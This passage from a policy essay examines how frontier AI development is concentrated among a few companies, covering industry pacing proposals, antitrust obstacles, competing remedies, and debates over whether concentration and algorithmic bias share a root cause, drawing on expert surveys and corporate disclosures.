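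Altman and Musk supported him, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported on 15 September that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His position is that a company can be careful without an agreement. That is true of any one company, but it doesn't help if another is careless.

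His dissent also illustrates a second form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one party can block an action that requires everyone's agreement. Suppose a pause works only if all six leading companies join, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all six agree is only 26%. With three companies it is 51%, so a concentrated industry has an advantage in agreeing to a pause.

Competition law is a further obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the damage to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without weighing anything. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four ways to organise one, which Jide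 Alaga and Jonas Schuett had set out in 2023:

- **Each developer decides for itself to pause, under public pressure.** The legal risk is small, because there is no agreement.
- **Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities.** The risk is considerable, because a court could condemn the contract without considering its benefits.
- **Each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of them.** This is uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
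- **A law requires the pause.** Developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The lawful voluntary version is therefore the easiest to undermine. Only legislation both binds every company and is clearly legal. Litigation is a real risk. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Chief executives' praise for each other's essays does not necessarily amount to an agreement, and on Felstead's analysis much would depend on whether the companies had made one.

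Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes two ways to protect cooperation on safety without a general antitrust waiver. Congress could create a safe harbour modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, or the antitrust agencies could issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss release dates could also use those discussions to keep prices up. An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would carry less of this danger than one for agreeing on release dates.

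In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to be able to block training or a release. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Congress had passed no new law by then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

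Of these proposals, the waiting period is the most interesting for concentration, because it would slow the feedback loop in which a leading company uses its latest model to help build the next one. Ninety days is about three quarters of the four-month lag between the best closed and open-weight models, so followers could close much of the gap if they kept working while the leader waited. A pause for every company would instead preserve their current ranking, which is one reason to be wary when the leading company asks for one.

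Writing about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race between unregulated companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Slowdowns are also hard to verify. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. A few weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This doesn't refute the argument for pacing, but it does mean that companies have little reason to slow down just because a competitor says it has.

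### Comparing the remedies

Governments can change the number of developers, what outsiders can get from them, or the rules they all follow. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, not a measured size.

| Remedy | Concentration | Racing | Misuse | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Prevents increases through mergers, but not through growth | Keeps more racers in the race | Little effect | Little effect |
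| Rules giving rivals and customers fair access to leading models | Reduces dependence, but leaves the models with the same owners | Makes a lead less valuable, but helps followers keep up | Depends on whether the developer can still screen users | Helps if researchers get access too |
| Public computing power | Reduces it modestly | Little effect, unless the public pays for new frontier models | Little effect if users are screened | Helps outsiders audit models and serve neglected languages |
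| Open weights | Spreads models, but not the chips to run them at scale | Helps followers catch up | Increases it, and nobody can recall a copy | Lets anyone correct a model, but copies also spread its faults |
| Joint safety standards | Can increase it by adding fixed costs | Reduce it if they bind everyone | Reduce it | Help only if they cover bias |

Merger control conflicts most directly with the race model, because Armstrong and colleagues conclude from it that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. Still, competition authorities would give up a lot by allowing mergers for this reason, since a merger is hard to undo and reducing enmity between teams could bring the same benefit.

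Access rules can be more precise. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit its lead without giving rivals its newest and most dangerous model. But every buyer would also have to secure the weights it bought, and thieves would have more places to steal them from.

Public funding could provide computing power to outside evaluators who now depend on developers for it. The effect on safety depends mostly on how the computing power is used. Researchers can use it to test existing models, which adds scrutiny, but a publicly funded laboratory that uses it to train frontier models becomes another competitor.

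In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not alter the concentration of power in AI, and that companies' talk of openness often makes it worse. Their conclusion counts against open weights, which otherwise appear to be the most thorough answer to concentration. An open release can let others inspect, reuse and build on a model, but building and using AI also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and the large companies keep most of these. These companies can also profit from improvements that outsiders make without pay.

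This argument is convincing about who can build the next frontier model or serve 100 million users, but less so about a single customer's dependence on an AI company. A Canadian hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model and owned enough chips to run it could have ignored the American directive that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June. But a criminal can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The unilateralist's curse also applies most strongly to open release, because one company can release a model on its own and no one can reverse it.

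In *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues propose replacing large general models with thousands of specialised ones. Most of the team works for one company, Martian. Software "judges" would rate the models, and "routers" would send each question to the most suitable one. The scheme could give small developers a market and let users choose models with less bias. But whoever ran the dominant router would decide which developers got customers, and the scheme wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous general model.

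Joint standards do the most to limit racing and misuse, but the strongest complaint about them is that they protect incumbents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $70 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the number used to train current frontier models. A start-up that adapted an open-weight model above that threshold might then face the full burden.

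If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, a threshold near 10²⁷ would spare almost all small companies and still cover the leaders. But it would miss some dangerous models, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power, and smaller models that anyone can download and modify may have few safeguards left. Legislators could reduce the conflict by basing the heaviest duties on what a model can do in tests, and by paying for testing when a company can't afford it.

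## One problem or two

Most of the remedies for concentration in that comparison do little about bias, which is puzzling if the two are one problem. Some writers reply that concentration and bias share a cause that these remedies don't address, which is that the people who build AI answer to very few of the people it affects. Others consider them separate problems, because a fair system can still serve someone whom no one can check. Still others, mainly in economics and competition law, would leave safety out of the discussion of concentration.

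### A shared root

Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher, summed up the shared-root view in the title of a 2020 *Nature* article, *Don't Ask if Artificial Intelligence Is Good or Fair, Ask How It Shifts Power*. Police forces, hospitals and employers use AI to make decisions about people who usually can't question it, and Kalluri argued that researchers mostly serve the decision-makers. In her view, calling a system "fair" or "good" doesn't change this, because the words are vague enough to fit any system. She wanted research that would let the people affected by a system investigate it, contest it and, if necessary, dismantle it.

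Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, described in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) how a few companies came to shape what people know about AI. The advances of the 2010s depended on data and computing power that those companies already had. University researchers then needed the companies for equipment, funding and jobs, and so had reasons to avoid asking awkward questions.

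In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both problems to a set of beliefs. They argue that the ambition to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that many of that movement's prejudices survive among the people trying to build it. They write that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

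*Artificial Power*, AI Now's 2025 report, focuses more on how the industry makes its money. It treats whether ChatGPT is useful as less important than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Its recommendations include organising workers and writing rules that don't rely on companies' good faith.

### What the root explains

These works make different claims about causes. Gebru and Torres's claim about beliefs is the hardest to connect to particular harms. Pymetrics was not trying to build AGI, yet its models disadvantaged Black applicants in about a tenth of positions. The fixed cost of training would push the industry towards a few firms whatever their leaders believed. Beliefs may explain why companies chose to build large general models, but the history of those beliefs can't explain why a given model makes particular errors.

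Whittaker's account implies that concentration can also hide bias, and Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is an example. She left after managers told her to either withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias, or remove the names of Google's employees from it. (She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.) The case shows that a company can put pressure on research into its own products, but the pressure didn't stop the paper from appearing three months later and becoming famous.

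Kalluri's claim is easier to test, because if bias persists when companies don't have to answer for it, forcing them to answer should reduce it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

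Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests public exposure made a difference.

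This supports Kalluri's account of what causes bias, or at least of why it persists. It also counts against treating bias and concentration as one problem, because IBM and Microsoft had as much control over their programs after the audit as before. Someone who thinks the two share a root cause can reply that one audit is a very weak form of accountability, and that the power to dismantle a system would have reduced both problems.

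Even strong accountability doesn't necessarily cure bias. Suppose a country's voters control the model that assesses benefit claims, and nine tenths of them speak the standard dialect. That majority could be content with a model that misreads the other tenth's claims. The minority would still get wrong decisions, even though no company had unchecked power over the model.

The shared root, a lack of accountability, also explains some kinds of concentration better than others. Power concentration already means a lack of checks, so blaming it on a lack of accountability comes close to repeating the definition. Capability concentration has causes of its own, such as the price of chips, so there would still be only a few frontier developers even if all of them were fully accountable to the public.

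### Who decides what is fair

Someone who thinks concentration and bias share a root could also argue that no single company could ever own a perfectly fair model, because somebody has to decide what "fair" means. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this choice is often unavoidable.

Take a bank whose model flags loan applicants it expects to default. Its precision is the share of flagged applicants who really would default, its catch rate is the share of defaulters it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of reliable borrowers it flags by mistake. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, then:

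false-alarm rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × catch rate

When *p* differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes can't have the same precision, catch rate and false-alarm rate for both. With 1,000 applicants in each group, and precision and catch rate both at 80%, the results are:

| Group | Would default | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
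| A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 40 | 5% |

The model is equally precise for both groups, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly refused a loan as one in group B. The bank can equalise the false alarm rates only by letting precision or the catch rate differ between the groups. Nobody can determine mathematically which inequality is worse, so whoever chooses exercises power over both groups.

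Anyone who calls a monopolist's model perfectly fair therefore has to say by which standard, unless the groups have the same default rate or the model makes no mistakes. The choice of standard can be wrong because of how it affects borrowers or because of who made it. If the applicants had voted for the standard, borrowers in group A would still face more false alarms, but they could not complain that the bank had decided for them. If the bank had chosen the same standard alone, they could complain about both the false alarms and the bank deciding for them.

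### A fair system in the wrong hands

Writers who treat the harms as separate often start from facial recognition. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum consider a system that works poorly on women of colour. Training it on more photographs of them would make its accuracy more equal, but would also perfect a tool for watching everyone. Kalluri agrees that a more accurate system is more harmful in the hands of an oppressive police force. Her argument supports treating the harms as separate as much as it supports the view that they share a root, because the harm she describes increases as the system becomes less biased.

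*A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. Keyes and colleagues audit the algorithm by standard methods and make it much fairer, more accountable and more transparent, but elderly people are still turned into food.

Frank Pasquale described the same shift of attention in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019). The first wave of researchers tried to improve existing systems, while the second asked whether anyone should use those systems at all and who should govern them. A police chief who bought a better face-recognition program could satisfy the first wave, but the second might still want the chief to let the city council ban it.

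These writers make a good case that removing bias can leave unchecked power in place or even strengthen it. Their case is weaker if "separate" means "unconnected", because a dominant supplier can spread one model's bias to thousands of employers and delay fixing it, since those employers have no other supplier to turn to. Separating the harms could also have a political drawback, because a company might advertise its progress on bias, which it can measure and control, as proof that it should be left alone.

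### A matter for economists

The view that concentration is purely an economic matter has a long history in American competition law. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork argued that the law's only legitimate goal is consumer welfare. By that standard, competition law should act against a dominant company if it raises prices or lets its products get worse, but not because of its power over society. Barr's worries about wages and small firms are also economic, but they are compatible with thinking that concentration affects safety.

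Air travel offers some support for this view. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, yet flying is very safe, which suggests that the danger comes from weak regulation rather than the number of firms. A practical argument is that competition authorities have measures, courts and decades of precedent for dealing with market power, but nothing comparable for power over society. And once people treat concentration as a safety issue, the largest companies can ask for exemptions from competition law on safety grounds.

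The comparison with aircraft shows that strong regulation can make a concentrated industry safe. Concentration may still matter when regulation is weak, as it still is for frontier AI. Aircraft makers also have to sell their aircraft to profit from them, so regulators and airlines can inspect every design. A frontier developer can profit from an AI model it never sells, which leaves a competition authority with little to measure.

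In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Customers who can't easily leave put less pressure on a company to improve its products. Vipra and Korinek therefore want regulators to set standards for the most capable models, including standards for safety and non-discrimination. If weaker pressure leaves a dangerous fault unrepaired for longer, concentration is a safety concern.

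Bork's view of the law has always had opponents. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that Congress had always meant the antitrust laws to limit private power as well as prices.

The kind of remedy can't settle the matter either. A tax on alcohol is an economic measure, and governments use it partly to reduce road deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that guardrails on models may not be enough to deal with market concentration and other structural causes of risk, so governments may also need competition policy and labour protections.

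The three views answer the tests as follows:

| | Shared root | Separate harms | Economic matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can each harm occur alone? | In theory | Yes | Yes |
| Do the causes differ? | No, both come from a lack of accountability | Largely | Yes, scale and cost on one side, data and design on the other |
| Does the remedy for one leave the other in place? | Only if the remedy is shallow | Yes, and it can make the other worse | Yes |
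| What does the view have trouble explaining? | Audits that reduce bias without reducing control | Bias that spreads because one supplier dominates | Danger from models that nobody sells |

### Would one root make one problem?

Even if the shared-root view is right about causes, a common cause doesn't make concentration and bias one problem, though it is a good reason to prevent their harms together. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and quitting lowers the risk of both. Doctors still treat the two diseases differently, and a patient can die of one without having the other.

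Researchers don't merge representational and allocative harm on such grounds. Someone who thinks bias and concentration share a root could reply that their case is different, because concentration gets in the way of fixing bias. The company whose model is biased also decides whether to fix it, whereas a stereotype in an image search doesn't stop a bank from correcting its loan model.

This is the best argument for dealing with concentration and bias together, and it suggests that checks on companies should come early, since other repairs may depend on them. But the two are still separate problems, because removing an obstacle to fixing bias doesn't itself fix the bias.

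### What the experts thought

Neither the texts nor the tests show how serious the two harms are. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from AI in the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by those percentages. One expert on discrimination, for example, gave 70% to substantial harm and 30% to severe harm, for a score of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3.

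| | Power centralization | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3.47 | At most 3.44 |
| Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, current practices | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) | More than 5% |
| The same with pragmatic mitigations | 11% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | At most 21.6% |
| Experts who claimed expertise in it | 80 | 100 |

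The study's text gives exact scores only for the highest-ranked risks. Discrimination isn't among them, so its entries in the table are limits inferred from the rankings and the study's general statements. These limits show that power centralization ranked above discrimination on severity and as a top concern, but not by how much.

The severity scores come from different, overlapping groups, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. People who study power centralization may have chosen the subject because it alarms them, and so may people who study discrimination. The question about top concerns is a better comparison, since every expert saw all 24 risks. If the experts had picked three at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of them. Nearly twice that share picked power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. But the list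 split bias into discrimination and unequal performance across groups, so experts worried about bias may have divided their votes.

The scale probably also favours higher ratings for power centralization. Under MIT FutureTech's definitions, "clear to systemic discrimination" counts as minor harm, the same level as non-fatal injuries. Discrimination counts as catastrophic only when it amounts to global systemic oppression. A lasting authoritarian regime, which many people fear concentrated power will lead to, counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The experts had to rate each risk by the highest level that any kind of harm would reach, so discrimination could still score highly through deaths or lost money. One expert expected biased decisions in recruitment, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year, which would count as severe.

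The 18% also covers outcomes other than somebody seizing power, because the category combines control with unfair distribution. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, killed more than a million people or ended democracy worldwide. An expert who expected AI to cost workers more than $100 billion could call that catastrophic without expecting anyone to seize power. However, the study listed inequality and unemployment as a separate risk, so experts may have counted some of these concerns there instead.

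Saeri and colleagues add that specialists in a risk often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record, including this one. The interval from 12.1% to 24.8% measures only the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion. Still, even a probability far below 18% would be alarming for harm on this scale.

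The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would reduce the probability of catastrophe from power centralization by about two fifths, from 18% to 11%, and from competitive dynamics, the risk that developers race and neglect safety, by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be, so they may have had very different policies in mind.

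The study also found the gap that the shared-root view predicts. For nearly all the risks, the experts considered the public highly or extremely vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. This supports the claim that the people who build AI are not the people it harms. It doesn't support treating the harms as one problem. The same gap appeared for risks as different as fraud, environmental damage and weapons, so if it were enough to make two risks one problem, nearly all the risks in the study would be one problem.

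### What companies admit

In a companion study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which of the 24 risks large companies acknowledge in public. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that recognised a risk. People then checked the result for every company and risk.

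| Risk | 100 largest companies | The 13 general-purpose developers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | 11 |
| Power centralization | 0 | 0 |

The largest companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk. None of them acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, though the Delphi experts had put all three among the five most severe risks. Across the whole list, severity and acknowledgement had no clear relationship (a rank correlation of −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28).

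Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to others. This fits the contrast between bias and concentration well. A biased hiring model can lead to a lawsuit, which investors want to hear about, but few investors would see a company's growing power as a risk to their investment. The company's lawyers would also object to a sentence in the annual report that a competition authority could quote in court.

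Companies' silence about concentration is therefore weak evidence that executives consider it harmless. It is stronger evidence that voluntary disclosure is incomplete, since a regulator who relied on companies to name their own risks would learn a good deal about bias without learning anything about concentrated power. Companies can also mention a risk without addressing it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed.

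The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, three of the developers that matter most here. Including Anthropic, at least, might have changed the result. In January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, named AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, though he wrote this in an essay, not an annual report.

The documents date from early 2026 or before. When Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record in June, only 16 responded. A bank's warning about depending on one AI supplier might also not have counted, since the category covers power and resources accumulating in a few hands, not a customer's dependence.

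### Does bias dominate AI ethics?

People who worry about concentration sometimes complain that AI ethics is mostly about bias. Official guidelines partly support this. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found justice and fairness in 68 of them and transparency in 73. None of the eleven principles it identified was about who controls AI. The lists of AI risks behind the MIT repository are less lopsided, but they also mention discrimination more often than power centralization.

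A field can discuss a subject often without examining it in depth. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read papers from four years of two leading AI ethics conferences. They judged that most dealt only shallowly with AI's effects on marginalised groups, and called for more attention to historical and structural inequalities of power. On their reading, the field had neglected power even in its work on bias.

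In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who are among the field's best-known critics, replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the concentration of power in a few hands. Forethought and 80,000 Hours, which belong to the community the four were criticising, have since made concentrated power a priority.

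The AI safety and AI ethics communities seldom work together. For *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed more than 6,000 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities. The first figure is less striking if one community is much larger than the other. If people chose collaborators at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within one community when the two were the same size, and 68% would when one was four times the size of the other.

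Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom, so their results can't show how much either community studies concentration. Their study would also have missed most of the research on it by lawyers, economists and political scientists, who publish elsewhere. But the division between the two communities may help explain why the subject has been slow to develop. When they write about concentration, ethics researchers tend to focus on the power that companies already have over workers, data and critics, while safety researchers tend to focus on a future in which someone might take over a country. A researcher who reads only one of these literatures could easily miss what the other covers.

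The two communities don't have to agree on a theory before they act. In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Legal protection for outside evaluators is a good candidate because both communities need it. Open weights are a poor candidate because someone who studies bias may want every model open to inspection, while someone who fears bioweapons may want the most capable ones kept closed. A legislator choosing between them would have to decide which harm matters more.
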